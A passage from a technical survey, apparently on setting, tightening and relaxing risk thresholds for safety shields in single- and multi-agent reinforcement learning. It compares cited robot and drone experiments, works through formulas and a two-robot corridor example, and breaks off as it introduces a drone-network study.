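The division works directly if the metric is the probability that the current step will cause a violation, given the state and the actions of all agents. It also works for a model checker's value, val(a), although that value covers the rest of the episode and adding it up seems to count the same danger repeatedly. The solution is to count only the risk that each action adds. Let V(s) be the lowest achievable chance of a violation between state s and the end of the episode. If the model is exact,

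chance of a violation = V(s₀) + E[ Σ ( val(aₜ) − V(sₜ) ) ]

where s₀ is the starting state. The equation holds because val(aₜ) is the average of V over the possible next states, so the intermediate terms cancel out. An action that passes a threshold of δ adds at most δ. If no action passes and the shield falls back on the least risky one, that action adds nothing. Over 100 joint actions, the chance of a violation is therefore at most V(s₀) + 100δ.

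This bound does not hold for a shield that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead, because such a shield can miss traps like those in the Pac-Man experiment.

Equal shares also waste the allowance that harmless steps leave unused. Heck and colleagues describe an "optimistic" shield for a single agent that keeps a running total of the extra risk taken. Once the total exceeds the limit, the shield allows only the safest actions. In their experiments it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its guarantee is limited because it tracks only one of the possible courses of events. Their "pessimistic" shield uses the worst case for the others, and in practice it allowed the same actions as a shield with no tolerance for risk.

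A safety critic's output is harder to convert into an accident rate. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) presents a single-agent method called SQRL. The agent first practises where failures do little harm, and the critic then blocks risky actions while the agent learns a more demanding task. The critic discounts later failures, so its default threshold of 0.1 does not correspond to a 10% accident rate. With the default discount factor of 0.7, the critic allows an action that is certain to cause a crash seven steps later.

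Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, offer a conversion for a single agent:

ε = (1 − γ) · (χ − recent failure rate)

Here χ is the acceptable chance of failure in an episode, and ε is the threshold on the critic's estimate for each action. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the formula in effect spreads χ over 100 steps. If χ is 0.05 and the agent has not failed recently, ε is 0.0005. If it failed in 3% of recent episodes, ε falls to 0.0002. The formula comes from a proof that also depends on the critic's errors, so an inaccurate critic weakens the connection between χ and the real failure rate.

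A barrier function measures a margin in metres, so the designer needs to know the size of the position errors to convert that margin into a risk. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, an extra margin of 37 centimetres leaves a risk of about 0.000125. This calculation depends entirely on rare, extreme errors, which are often more common in practice than a normal distribution predicts. The δ-shield's limit has no such conversion because it rises with the risk of the safest available action.

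Even a metric of the right kind may be too coarse. Showing with 95% confidence that an action's risk is below 0.000125 takes about 24,000 accident-free trials in the same situation. A learned metric will seldom be based on that much data for any situation, especially at the start.

### Early caution and its limits

Operators have good reason to start with a conservative threshold, because they can relax it later but cannot undo a fatal accident. The estimates are also least accurate early in training.

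The designer can build this caution into the metric instead of the threshold. The robust shield of Brorholt and colleagues rates an action by the highest risk compatible with the data so far. The range of possible risks narrows with experience, so the shield gradually allows more actions at the same threshold.

A conservative threshold gives little protection, however, if the metric scores dangerous actions as safe. For example, raising the learned team shield's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would probably block few actions at first, because its initial scores are all likely to be close to 1.

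Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried to avoid this weakness by training their critic to overestimate risk. Training raises the estimates for actions that the current policy prefers and lowers them for actions already in the data, so unfamiliar actions tend to look more dangerous. The agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and carries out the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none meets the threshold. Even with χ = 0, the strictest possible setting, the agent still failed quite often early in training.

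This is probably because the formula keeps ε at or below zero when χ = 0, so an action with any estimated risk fails the test. The agent then always takes the action the critic rates safest, but an untrained critic's ratings are unreliable. The argument for a conservative start is therefore strongest when the shield has a reliable model or a fallback action known to be safe.

### False blocks that never correct themselves

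The case for a permissive start is that a shield learns nothing about an action it never allows. One of the estimators that Brorholt and colleagues use shows how a false block can become permanent. It estimates probabilities by counting outcomes, with some extra weight for each possible outcome at the beginning. Suppose that an action has one safe and one unsafe outcome, and the designer sets this weight to 2. After n safe trials and no accidents, the estimated risk is

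1 / (n + 2)

An action's estimated risk starts at 50% and falls to 5% after 18 safe trials. If the threshold is 5%, however, the shield blocks the action before its first trial. As long as other actions pass the shield, the agent never tries the blocked one, and its estimate stays at 50% even if its true risk is one in a million.

The shield is more likely to correct a missed danger, because the resulting accidents raise its risk estimate until it blocks the action. However, eighteen trials of an action with a true risk of 40% would cause about seven accidents.

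Srinivasan and colleagues encountered the problem at the start of training, when their critic predicted failure after most actions and rejected most of the safe ones. They suggest that one cause may have been that a cautious action can look dangerous if a careless policy takes over afterwards and fails. As a workaround, they let the unrestricted policy choose the future actions in the critic's training targets, although their theory called for the restricted policy. During practice they also favoured actions with an estimated risk just below the threshold, which gave the critic more data near the boundary. The extra data helps with borderline cases, but not with safe actions whose estimated risk is far too high.

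Another solution, mentioned by Brorholt and colleagues, is to judge each action by the lowest risk compatible with the data. This optimistic shield allows almost every action when there is little data, and becomes stricter as evidence of danger accumulates. It and the robust shield should eventually make nearly the same decisions about actions that the agent tries often, but they can differ permanently over actions that the robust shield never allows.

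But blocking can also improve the data. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tested shields that tolerate no risk, using single agents with limited information about their surroundings. In a maze with hidden traps, an unshielded agent that chose actions at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded one reached the exit after about 47. The shield removed crashes from the agent's experience and added successes, which would otherwise have been rare.

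Agents still benefited from this early experience after the shield was removed. In one experiment, Carr and colleagues shielded agents for the first 1,000 of 5,000 episodes and then either switched the shield off at once or applied it less and less often. The table gives the average number of violations during learning across six tasks.

| Shield during training | Violations |
|---|---|
| None | 3,153 |
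| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 |
| Phased out gradually | 27 |
| Always on | 0 |

A strict starting threshold therefore need not hold back learning if the shield's model is sound. These shields were built from a correct list of possible transitions, so they did not have to learn from the actions they blocked. The risk of permanent false blocks is greatest when a shield learns its metric from the same episodes it restricts. If a block ends the episode instead of replacing the action, the agents also lose the experience they would have gained from the rest of that episode.

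### Fixed thresholds compared in single-agent experiments

Few studies vary the threshold and keep everything else the same. The main comparisons all involve one learning agent.

| Study | Task | Settings compared | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2020) | five simulated robot tasks | several values of χ | curves from four runs |
| Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) | a bridge between lava pits | 0.05 and 0.2 | example routes |
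| Carr and colleagues (2022) | a rover with limited fuel | zero tolerance and no shield | curves for several episode lengths |
| Pranger and Könighofer (2026) | a slippery path beside lava | 0.001, 0.01 and no shield | curves averaged over five runs |

Bharadhwaj and colleagues used five tasks in which simulated agents steered around traps, pushed a block with a robot arm or walked on four legs. A stricter χ led to fewer failures in every task, but reward rose more slowly. After about 500 episodes, the failure rate dropped below the chosen limit. This is the broadest of the four comparisons, but it does not isolate the effect of blocking, because χ also limits how the policy changes during training.

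In the SQRL experiment, the agent could take a short route across a narrow bridge or a longer one around the lava. Random disturbances made the bridge risky. With a threshold of 0.05 the agent took the longer route, and with 0.2 it crossed the bridge. Srinivasan and colleagues report that this was consistent over several trials, but they do not give failure rates or rewards for the two settings.

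The lower threshold also lets the critic detect danger further ahead. With the discount factor of 0.65 listed for this task, a certain fall four steps ahead scores 0.18, which is below a threshold of 0.2, so the action is allowed. With a threshold of 0.05, an action leading to a certain fall is allowed only if the fall is at least seven steps away. Part of the extra caution may therefore come from looking further ahead rather than from a lower tolerance for risk. Changing the discount factor along with the threshold would make a comparison of the two thresholds hard to interpret.

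Pranger and Könighofer worked with an exact model, so their thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 have a clearer meaning. Each limits the calculated risk of slipping into the lava, which in effect determines how far the agent must stay from the edge. With either shield, the agent earned a high reward early in training and committed only a few violations. The paper describes no difference between the two, so it supports using a shield but gives little help in choosing between these values.

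In another of their tasks, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a moving opponent, and the shield allowed no risk. The shielded agent learned quickly, while the unshielded one kept getting caught and received little reward. Even the most conservative threshold did not prevent learning here, because the shield still allowed a safe route to the goal.

A shield can prevent an agent from reaching its goal when the safe route takes too long. In the fuel task of Carr and colleagues, a rover had to cross a six-by-six grid with uncertain movements and a small battery. Whenever it risked straying too far from a charging station, the shield sent it back to recharge. In episodes of about 13 steps, the shielded rover never reached the goal, whereas an unshielded one often did by risking an empty battery. This disadvantage faded in longer episodes because the shielded rover could make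 several attempts. A designer who starts with a conservative threshold should therefore check that the episodes are long enough for cautious agents to finish.

### Tight limits in teams

Caution can reduce a team's reward more than a single agent's, because some rewards are available only when several agents do the right thing together. Suppose four robots have to meet at one place, and each has a separate shield that independently allows it to approach half the time. All four can then approach together only one time in sixteen. Agents that never meet cannot learn to coordinate, however much they practice elsewhere.

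Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) observed a similar problem with cost budgets in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*. They trained teams with a Lagrangian version of MAPPO. In two games with an opponent, agents stayed still early in training to avoid collisions and then failed at their task.

Their method, E2C, gives agents a bonus for observations they have not made before. In simple environments, the bonus is 1 divided by the number of times the agent has made the observation in that episode. An agent can get this bonus by moving carefully to a new place, whereas the usual entropy bonus rewards random actions, which can easily cause a collision near a teammate.

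The researchers tested this with six simulated rovers that had to observe points of interest in groups. When each observation required two rovers and the cost limit was 2, the team with the usual entropy bonus performed worst because its penalties kept growing. A team with no exploration bonus had slightly fewer collisions than E2C but did much worse at the task. When the task required four rovers and the limits were higher, the teams without E2C achieved some success. The required group size changed along with the limits, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limits.

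Across larger teams of rovers, E2C earned about as much reward as unconstrained agents, with roughly half the collisions. In two games, the agents in *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025) again performed the task better than agents trained with an ordinary constrained method. A limit on risk therefore need not prevent coordination if the agents have another reason to explore. It is uncertain how far this applies to shields, because a penalty can make a whole area unattractive, while a well-designed shield blocks only the dangerous actions within it.

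No published study appears to compare several numerical thresholds for the same shield in a team of learning agents. The two team shields that Yang and Yoshida compared both allow no collisions, and the method in which Zhang and colleagues varied a safety parameter does not block actions. The single-agent results suggest that a stricter threshold will also reduce violations in a team if the metric is sound, but they do not show how much coordination the team would lose.

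### Choosing the starting value

The starting threshold should depend on how much harm a violation would cause. Slow robots that bump into each other in a padded test area can carry on, so the designer can decide how many collisions are acceptable during training and divide that number by the expected number of decisions to get the threshold. If a violation could kill someone, the expected number of violations over the whole of training has to be far below one, and the resulting threshold will usually be too small for a learned metric to test.

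Next, before the shield blocks any actions, the designer should use it to score actions in a simulator or in recorded data, and compare the scores with how often violations followed. In a team, this test should include teammates that explore, because a metric that is accurate when teammates behave well may be far too low during training. If actions with scores of 0.0001 and 0.01 turn out to be equally dangerous, a threshold between those scores won't separate safer actions from more dangerous ones.

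Having a simulator affects the choice of starting threshold most. Violations in a simulator waste only computing time, so the team can start with a permissive threshold and encounter danger often, which gives the metric examples of it. The designer can then try several thresholds and choose the most permissive one that meets the risk target, with some allowance for differences between the simulator and reality. Srinivasan and colleagues likewise recommend tuning the threshold during the practice phase, because testing values on the real task would be unsafe.

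| Harm | Metric | Simulator | Starting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | any | optional | permissive, with a limit on total violations |
| Irreversible | accurate model | optional | calculated from the risk target, or zero if a safe way to do the task exists |
| Irreversible | learned or untested | available | permissive in the simulator, conservative on the real machines |
| Irreversible | learned or untested | none | none is adequate until the harm is smaller or the metric is better |

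In the last case, the designer can often make the harm reversible by reducing speeds, adding padding or training with fewer robots at a time. Existing data can also help. When Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave their critic 1,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe before training a simulated car, the car failed much less often while it learned.

A designer who starts with a conservative threshold also needs a plan for finding false blocks, since waiting will not reveal them. The designer can record which actions the shield blocks most often and test them under controlled conditions. In the corridor, for example, A could advance towards a soft dummy in place of B. Such tests would provide the data that blocking had prevented, without requiring a lower threshold for the whole team.

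## Changing the threshold during training

A threshold that suits the first hundred episodes may be too loose or too strict for the next thousand, as the agents become more skilled and the metric becomes more accurate. The designer can start with a permissive threshold and tighten it, start with a conservative one and relax it, or use a rule that moves it in either direction in response to events.

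The effect of changing the threshold depends on which actions the shield then allows. That depends as much on the metric as on the threshold, so a shield can become more permissive while its threshold stays the same or even falls. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with a single robot, vehicle or simulated agent.

### From permissive to conservative

*Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, Liu et al., 2024) presents D-ATACOM, a method that starts with a permissive threshold and adjusts it automatically. A neural network estimates how far the agent will exceed a safety limit in the future and how uncertain that estimate is. The safety metric is the average of the worst plausible outcomes under the network's estimate. The system uses a model of the robot's movements to convert each proposed action into one intended to keep this metric at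 or below the threshold δ.

Setting δ to zero would not work, because the network's estimate is always slightly above zero. Instead, the method updates δ after every episode by comparing the estimates with the costs that actually followed. For a single state, the update amounts to moving δ towards

estimated cost − (actual cost − budget)

where the budget is the future cost that the designer accepts. Suppose that δ is 2, the estimate is 3 and the budget is 1. If the actual cost is 5, the formula gives −1, so δ falls, although a further function keeps it above zero. If the actual cost is 0.5, the formula gives 3.5, and δ rises.

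The update can loosen the threshold even when the cost is over budget, although Günster and colleagues describe it as tightening the threshold in that case and loosening it when the cost is under budget. For example, an actual cost of 1.5 is over budget, but the formula gives 2.5 and δ rises because the network had estimated twice the true cost. The update therefore also compensates for a metric that overestimates danger.

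The researchers compared this rule with several fixed values of δ in simulated air hockey, where a three-jointed arm had to hit a puck without touching the edge of the table. With a small fixed δ, the arm explored little and its reward rose slowly. It also took longer to become safe, because the network had too little experience to estimate the danger well. A larger fixed δ solved the exploration problem but led to more violations. The adaptive δ started high and settled at a lower value, which gave a good compromise between reward and safety. The paper shows this comparison only as curves.

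Lowering the threshold δ during training does not necessarily reduce freedom to act. A map of the table during training shows that the area the system treated as safe shrank early on, then grew until it covered much of the table, probably because the estimated risk fell faster than δ as the network and the policy improved.

The rule can also tighten δ too far. In another task, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a target. With budgets of 0.1 and 5 (the main experiment used 40), which the agent could not meet, δ shrank towards zero and the cart stayed near its starting position, balancing the pole. A Lagrangian method lost less performance under a budget it could not meet, because it only gave violations more weight and set no explicit limit. Günster and colleagues consider the stricter behaviour preferable where safety matters more than the task. Even so, a designer would want a warning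 when δ approaches zero, because a robot that has stopped attempting the task can appear to have learned to be safe.

A schedule fixed in advance avoids this feedback. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, start with a generous cost budget and reduce it in a straight line:

d′ = ( η − (η − 1) · min(e_max, e) / e_max ) · d

Here d is the final budget, η is the starting factor, e is the current epoch (a fixed block of training), and e_max is the epoch at which the reduction ends. With a final budget of 25, a starting factor of 2 and a reduction over 100 epochs, the budget is 50 at the start, 37.5 after 50 epochs, and 25 from epoch 100 on. Zhang and Guo used the same final budget and starting factor but completed the reduction in 50 epochs, or about the first 15% of training.

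This number is a cost budget, not a threshold on each action, and the method never blocks an action. It adds the cost so far to a safety critic's estimate of the cost still to come, then multiplies the reward by a weight that depends on the total. The weight is close to 1 when the total is well within the budget, 0 when it equals the budget, about −2 when it is one unit over, and about −8 when it is two units over. The formula works as intended only if the original reward is positive, because a negative weight turns a negative reward into a positive one.

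Zhang and Guo tested the schedule by removing it in two tasks where a simulated robot drove to goals among hazards. With a fixed budget instead, the robot earned much less reward early in training in the easier task. In the harder task, it earned significantly less reward, and the results varied more between runs. The schedule mainly affected reward, not the cost of the learned behaviour. Each result comes from only three runs.

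The looser threshold early in training permits more unsafe behavior. Each epoch had 30,000 steps, or 30 full-length episodes. By the formula, the schedule permitted about 19,000 more units of cost over the first 1,500 episodes than a fixed budget of 25 would have, with each unsafe step incurring at most one unit. This extra cost is harmless in a simulator but would be hard to justify on real machines.

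### From conservative to permissive

Better knowledge of the environment can justify relaxing a shield that starts out strict. In the framework of *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an expert writes a safety rule that contains bounds on unknown quantities and uses a theorem prover to prove that the rule is safe whenever the bounds are correct. As measurements narrow the bounds, the shield permits more actions.

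One example is a train that must stop before a certain point, although the exact effect of its brakes is unknown. At speed v, with a guaranteed braking rate of b, it needs a distance of v² / 2b to stop. If the train travels at 20 metres per second and the shield can initially rely on only 0.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 400 metres. If measurements later show that the brakes deliver at least 0.8 metres per second squared, the distance falls to 250 metres. The shield then lets the train accelerate for longer, but still requires that it can stop in time. The expert must also prove that narrower bounds never turn a state that counted as safe into an unsafe one, so that the train cannot end up in a forbidden state because of new knowledge.

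Measurements contain noise, so every new bound has a small probability of being wrong. The system subtracts this probability from a safety budget, for example one in a million for all of training. When the budget is used up, the bounds stay fixed and the agent keeps learning under them. Waiting for more measurements gives a better bound for the same share of the budget, since averaging n equally relevant measurements divides the noise term by √n. On a track with a changing slope, however, measurements from far away are less relevant. A second learned policy decided when to use the measurements, and it did about as well as the best fixed schedule in both settings tested.

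This second policy receives only the times and locations of the measurements, not their values. If it had the values, it could discard the unfavourable ones and relax the shield based only on the favourable ones.

The table compares an agent without a shield, one whose shield kept its initial bounds, and one whose shield updated them. None of the shielded agents crashed during training or testing.

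| Task | Return, no shield | Return, fixed bounds | Return, updated bounds | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a single hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, low sensor noise | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on varied tracks, high sensor noise | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

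Updating the bounds recovered more than half of the reward lost to caution in every task. In the bridge task, the robot had to approach the river, switch on its lamp and search along the bank. It learned to cross when the bounds were updated, but never did with fixed bounds. The aircraft's shield at first allowed for the worst possible behavior from the other plane, and relaxed if observations showed that the other plane was following the standard avoidance procedure.

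These results are strong evidence that a shield can loosen during training without causing accidents. But they depend on an expert's model being correct and on the unknown quantities staying constant while the agent measures them.

### A fixed threshold with an improving model

Brorholt and colleagues' adaptive shield needs less expert knowledge. It keeps its threshold at a 5% risk over the next 100 steps and, by default, re-estimates the transition probabilities every 1,000 episodes. The researchers tested it in five simulated tasks, with 100 runs for each configuration, and compared it with an unshielded agent and with a shield that used the true probabilities.

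In most tasks, agents with the adaptive shield committed about as many violations during training as agents whose shield had the true probabilities. The advantage over unshielded agents was largest where risky behavior earned high rewards. In the "gravity" task, an agent collected rewards near a gravity well that could pull it in. The unshielded agent's final policy earned 30.35 but ended in a violation 99.2% of the time. With the adaptive shield, the agent earned 8.27 at a risk of 3.9%, and with the true probabilities it earned 19.86 at 4.5%. Because of imperfect knowledge, the agent with the adaptive shield therefore earned less than half the reward it could have earned at a similar risk.

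The adaptive shield did not always make the final policy safer. In a task where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, the risk was 8.3% with the adaptive shield and 7.3% without one. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent found an imperfect route early on, and the shield later kept the agent there because the route looked safe compared with alternatives the agent had seldom tried. Maps from another task likewise show agents following narrow paths and exploring little on either side.

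To counteract this, the researchers let the agent's random exploratory actions, about 5% of the total, bypass the shield. When they restricted exploration to allowed actions, agents in two of the tasks failed to find more rewarding routes. This approach suits a simulator, but on real machines it would remove protection when the agent behaves least predictably.

Updating the shield also disrupted learning. In three tasks, reward dropped after the first update, at episode 1,000, then recovered as the policy adapted. Before that update, the shield had so little data that nearly every action failed the 5% test, so it fell back on the actions with the lowest estimated risk. The update changed the set of allowed actions so much that the agent was effectively learning in a different environment, even though the threshold stayed the same.

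The researchers also varied the time between updates. The table gives the final policy's reward, followed by its probability of a violation.

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Path around a predator | Field of sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.94; 12.9% | −10.74; 9.7% | 78.71; 5.4% | −2.32; 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 14.89; 8.3% | 5.27; 4.5% | 57.05; 3.6% | 8.27; 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 14.72; 7.0% | 6.06; 4.0% | 57.93; 3.6% | 12.92; 8.2% |

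Frequent updates made the path around the predator less rewarding and less safe. They brought more reward at a higher risk among the sinkholes, and produced an agent that took no risks and achieved little near the gravity well. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no interval is best for every task. They suggest that future work could also change the threshold, starting with an optimistic shield to encourage exploration and gradually requiring more safety, but they have not tested this.

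### Thresholds that respond to events

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) describes ADVICE, a shield that, unlike a schedule, adjusts its caution to the agent's recent safety record. ADVICE has no model of the environment, so the agent first trains without protection, typically for 500 to 1,000 episodes. A neural network learns from this experience to place similar state-action pairs close together. The shield then finds the K_max nearest neighbours of each new state-action pair and allows the action if at least K of them were safe.

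K is the threshold, and a higher value is more conservative. If 7 of 10 neighbours were safe, the shield allows an action at K = 6 and blocks it at K = 8. After each episode, the algorithm recalculates K from the violations in a recent period and an earlier one. Bethell and colleagues advise against values below half of K_max, which would allow actions that are more likely to be unsafe than safe.

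ADVICE reduced violations by about half compared with other safe exploration methods, with competitive rewards. This result is for the whole system and does not isolate the effect of changing K. Raising K makes the shield stricter, but at some point it could reduce protection. In the published algorithm, when the shield rejects an action, it searches a set of alternatives for one that passes, and if none does, the agent's original action goes ahead. Raising K after a series of accidents makes it more likely that every alternative fails.

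A shield can also adjust its threshold within an episode. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, calculates a new limit on the cost of a single action at every step:

threshold = ( remaining budget / remaining steps ) · g

The factor g is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or its density is changing quickly. Suppose a car has a budget of 10 for 100 steps, and g is 1. The threshold starts at 0.1. If the car accumulates a cost of 1 in the first 50 steps, the threshold rises to 9 / 50 = 0.18.

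Under the formula, the shield does not necessarily become more conservative as the budget runs down, although Tomashevskiy describes it that way. As long as every action's cost stays within the threshold, the car uses at most an equal share of the remaining budget on each step, so the budget per remaining step stays the same or grows. It shrinks only after an action whose cost exceeds the threshold, for example because the cost estimate was wrong or no acceptable fallback action existed. Otherwise, any tightening comes from g. A car that takes only low-cost actions could reach its last step with most of the budget left and be allowed to use it all at once. A fixed upper limit on the threshold would prevent that.

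In tests on four simulated driving tasks with varying traffic, the shield reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. Cars came closer together with the shield than without it, so the improvement did not come simply from keeping a greater distance. The policy had already finished training, and the main comparison was with the same policy without a shield. The result supports filtering actions in changing traffic, but it does not show whether an adaptive threshold works better than a well-chosen fixed one, or how an agent would learn under an adaptive one.

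Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2024), in *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, replace the threshold with adjustable weights. Their robot has a controller that plans a few steps ahead and balances following the learning agent's proposed action against staying away from obstacles. A second learning agent, the supervisor, sets the weights at every step. It receives a large penalty if the robot crashes or gets stuck, and otherwise a penalty of

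distance to nearest obstacle × (difference between proposed and executed action)²

For the same difference between the actions, the penalty is ten times as large 2 metres from an obstacle as at 20 centimetres, so the supervisor learns to leave the first agent alone in open space and to intervene near obstacles.

The researchers compared this system with a carefully tuned controller that enforced a fixed minimum distance. The fixed controller prevented all collisions in three simulated environments, but in the two more crowded ones its robot reached the fewest goals of any method. The adjustable controller allowed a few collisions, but its robot reached more goals. Some methods without a controller of this kind caused up to 200 collisions. The supervisor worked better without information about the goal. When the researchers gave it that information and a reward for reaching the goal, it caused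 more collisions while exploring.

This suggests keeping the task reward out of any rule that adjusts a shield. Rewarding such a rule for finishing the task would also reward it for relaxing safety whenever doing so helps the robot finish.

### When the other agents are changing too

In *Learning Adaptive Safety for Multi-Agent Systems*, Berducci, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduce ASRL, a method that learns the coefficients of a barrier function together with the policy. One coefficient, α, limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. A small α makes a robot brake early, which is sensible when the other robot is unpredictable, but if both robots brake early, they may block each other's way. ASRL learns suitable values by interacting with the other agents and observing the resulting reward and cost.

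The researchers tested ASRL in a multi-robot system and in competitive racing, where it learned to cope with different kinds of behaviour and kept the cost of violations below a chosen limit. They also found that the choice of coefficients strongly influenced how the agents behaved as a group. These results support adapting a shield to the agents around it, but they do not show what happens when several agents adjust their shields at once, because each adjustment changes the conditions the others have adapted to.

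This can go wrong in the corridor. Suppose each robot has its own shield with a 5% threshold, and each shield estimates the risk of advancing from how often the other robot has advanced. B advances on 20% of steps, so A's estimated risk is 0.20 × 0.64 = 12.8%, and A has to wait. Because A always waits, B's estimated risk is zero.

The designer now raises both thresholds to 15% to give A more freedom. A's shield lets it advance, and A does so on half of its steps. Until B's shield updates its risk estimate, the robots collide on 6.4% of steps (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.64). B's estimated risk then rises to 32%, and its shield stops it from advancing even though its threshold is higher than before. With B waiting, A's risk falls to zero. The robots have collided several times, and the right of way has only passed from B to A.

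When two robots collide, the collision appears in both their records. A rule like ADVICE's, which adjusts thresholds after accidents, would therefore make both shields stricter, even if only one robot had behaved recklessly. Both robots might then wait until their records improved, and their shields might relax at the same time, leading to another collision. A single shield for joint actions avoids this cycle because it has only one threshold.

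Teammates that are still learning also undermine the main argument for gradual loosening. Feng and colleagues' bounds can safely narrow because the quantities they describe stay the same, but a teammate's policy changes during training. If A's shield has established that B advances on at most 1% of steps, B's next training update may make that bound false. A team shield that relies on such a bound needs a way to withdraw it, or a separate rule that prevents B from exceeding it.

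### Step size, timing and rollback

None of the studies above tests how quickly to change a threshold in a team of learning agents, so the rules below are inferences from the single-agent experiments and the corridor example.

The designer should judge the size of a threshold change by the actions it affects rather than by how far the threshold moves. In the corridor, raising the thresholds from 5% to 12% would have changed nothing, but going from 12% to 13% would have released A. Before a change, the designer can apply the shield to recently visited states with both the old and the new threshold and count the joint actions for which the decision differs. If a small increase would release many actions, the designer can release them in one part of the environment first. The highest risk among the newly allowed actions also matters, since one very dangerous action can outweigh many harmless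 ones.

A threshold change should take effect between episodes, with nothing else changed at the same time. The drops in reward that Brorholt and colleagues observed suggest waiting until the policies have adapted before judging the result or changing the threshold again. In a team, it also helps to test the new threshold first in a simulator, freezing every policy except that of the agent whose shield has changed. In the corridor example, this test would have revealed the collisions before the real robots met.

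The wait must also be long enough to provide evidence. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of episodes contain a violation, a team with fixed policies needs about 300 consecutive episodes without one. If the designer relaxes the threshold ten times and repeats this test each time, the chance of at least one wrong approval could be as high as 40%. Dividing the permitted error among the ten tests, much as Feng and colleagues divide their safety budget, raises the requirement to about 530 episodes per test. Because the agents continue to learn, even a passed test is weak evidence of how they will behave several thousand episodes later.

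Tightening the threshold requires less evidence than loosening it. If a violation could cause serious harm, one is enough reason to return to the stricter threshold while the designer investigates. Where some violations are acceptable, the designer can set a limit in advance. For example, a team with a true violation rate of 1% has only about a 2% chance of four or more violations in 100 episodes, so four would be a reasonable trigger. Near misses can provide an earlier warning because they are more common than collisions. A temporary drop in reward is not a reason to return to the stricter threshold, because the agents may still be adapting.

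The designer should save the policies, the metric and the shield's data along with each threshold, and restore them together when undoing a threshold change. If the designer returned both thresholds in the corridor to 5% and restored nothing else, B would remain blocked, because its estimated risk is now 32%, and A would keep its new right of way. Restoring only the threshold would also leave policies that have learned to rely on actions the shield now blocks, which can destabilise training, as it did with the learned team shield.

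After a rollback, the designer should keep only the record of violations from the failed attempt. Günster and colleagues store unsafe steps in a separate memory because a safer agent produces few new examples, and the old ones would otherwise disappear from the training data. Doing the same here would let the designer train the metric on the recorded violations before trying the more permissive threshold again.

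## Blocking, penalising or ending the episode when the threshold is crossed

However carefully the threshold is set and adjusted, agents will sometimes propose actions that cross it, so the system needs a rule for what happens next. In the corridor, suppose B proposes to advance just as A sets off. The system could warn both robots and let them decide, make B wait, make B wait and also subtract some reward, or end the episode and send both robots back to their starting positions. A warning may not prevent the collision. The other three responses do, but they give the robots different experience to learn from, which made a large difference in an experiment with a team of drones.

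### Warning the other agents

The mildest response is to share information without blocking any action. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) trains each agent in a team to estimate the probability that it will incur a safety cost within the next eight steps. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the agent posts a message on a shared board with a summary of its state, its intention, a signal about giving way and the estimate. Every agent reads up to three messages from others before it chooses an action. Training also includes a Lagrangian penalty for exceeding the team's cost budget.

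The threshold adjusts itself so that agents send messages on about 5% of occasions:

new threshold = threshold + 0.05 · (average message rate − 0.05)

If agents send messages 25% of the time, the threshold rises by 0.01 per update, so it goes from 0.10 to 0.20 in ten updates. An agent with an estimated risk of 15% would then stop warning its teammates, even if agents were sending more messages because the situation had become more dangerous. This rule keeps the board readable, but it would be a poor way to set a threshold for blocking actions.

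Patel and Truong compared their method with MAPPO-Lagrangian, which has the penalty but no warnings, on four simulated locomotion tasks. They trained each method three times per task, with a cost budget of 25 per episode.

| Four locomotion tasks | With warnings | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|
| Best average reward within the budget | 1,709 | 1,593 |
| Average cost at the end of training | 12.3 | 1.5 |
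| Highest cost during training, by task | 126 to 154 | 3 to 4 |
| Evaluation episodes over budget, by task | 29% to 45% | 0% |

The teams with warnings earned about 7% more, but early in training their costs rose to five to six times the budget. The warnings contributed to the higher reward. In one task, the best reward within the budget fell from 1,468 to 1,365 without the shared board, to 1,284 when agents sent messages at every step, and to 566 when the researchers stopped training the agents to predict danger.

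Another possible cause of the early violations is a lower starting penalty. According to the paper's list of settings, the penalty's weight started at 0.1 for the teams with warnings and at 0.78 for the others, so the teams with warnings had a weaker incentive to avoid violations at first. Patel and Truong acknowledge that violations on this scale may be unacceptable in some real systems. In two harder navigation tasks, no method met the budget. Warnings can improve coordination, but a team that must not have accidents during training also needs something that blocks actions.

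### Three responses in one drone experiment

*Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Learning for Dynamic Network Bridging* (Galliera, Mitsopoulos and colleagues, 2024) compared blocking, penalising and ending the episode in the same task. A team of simulated drones had to form a chain that relayed messages between two moving targets. Each drone could communicate only over a short distance, so the drones had to stay close together without colliding.

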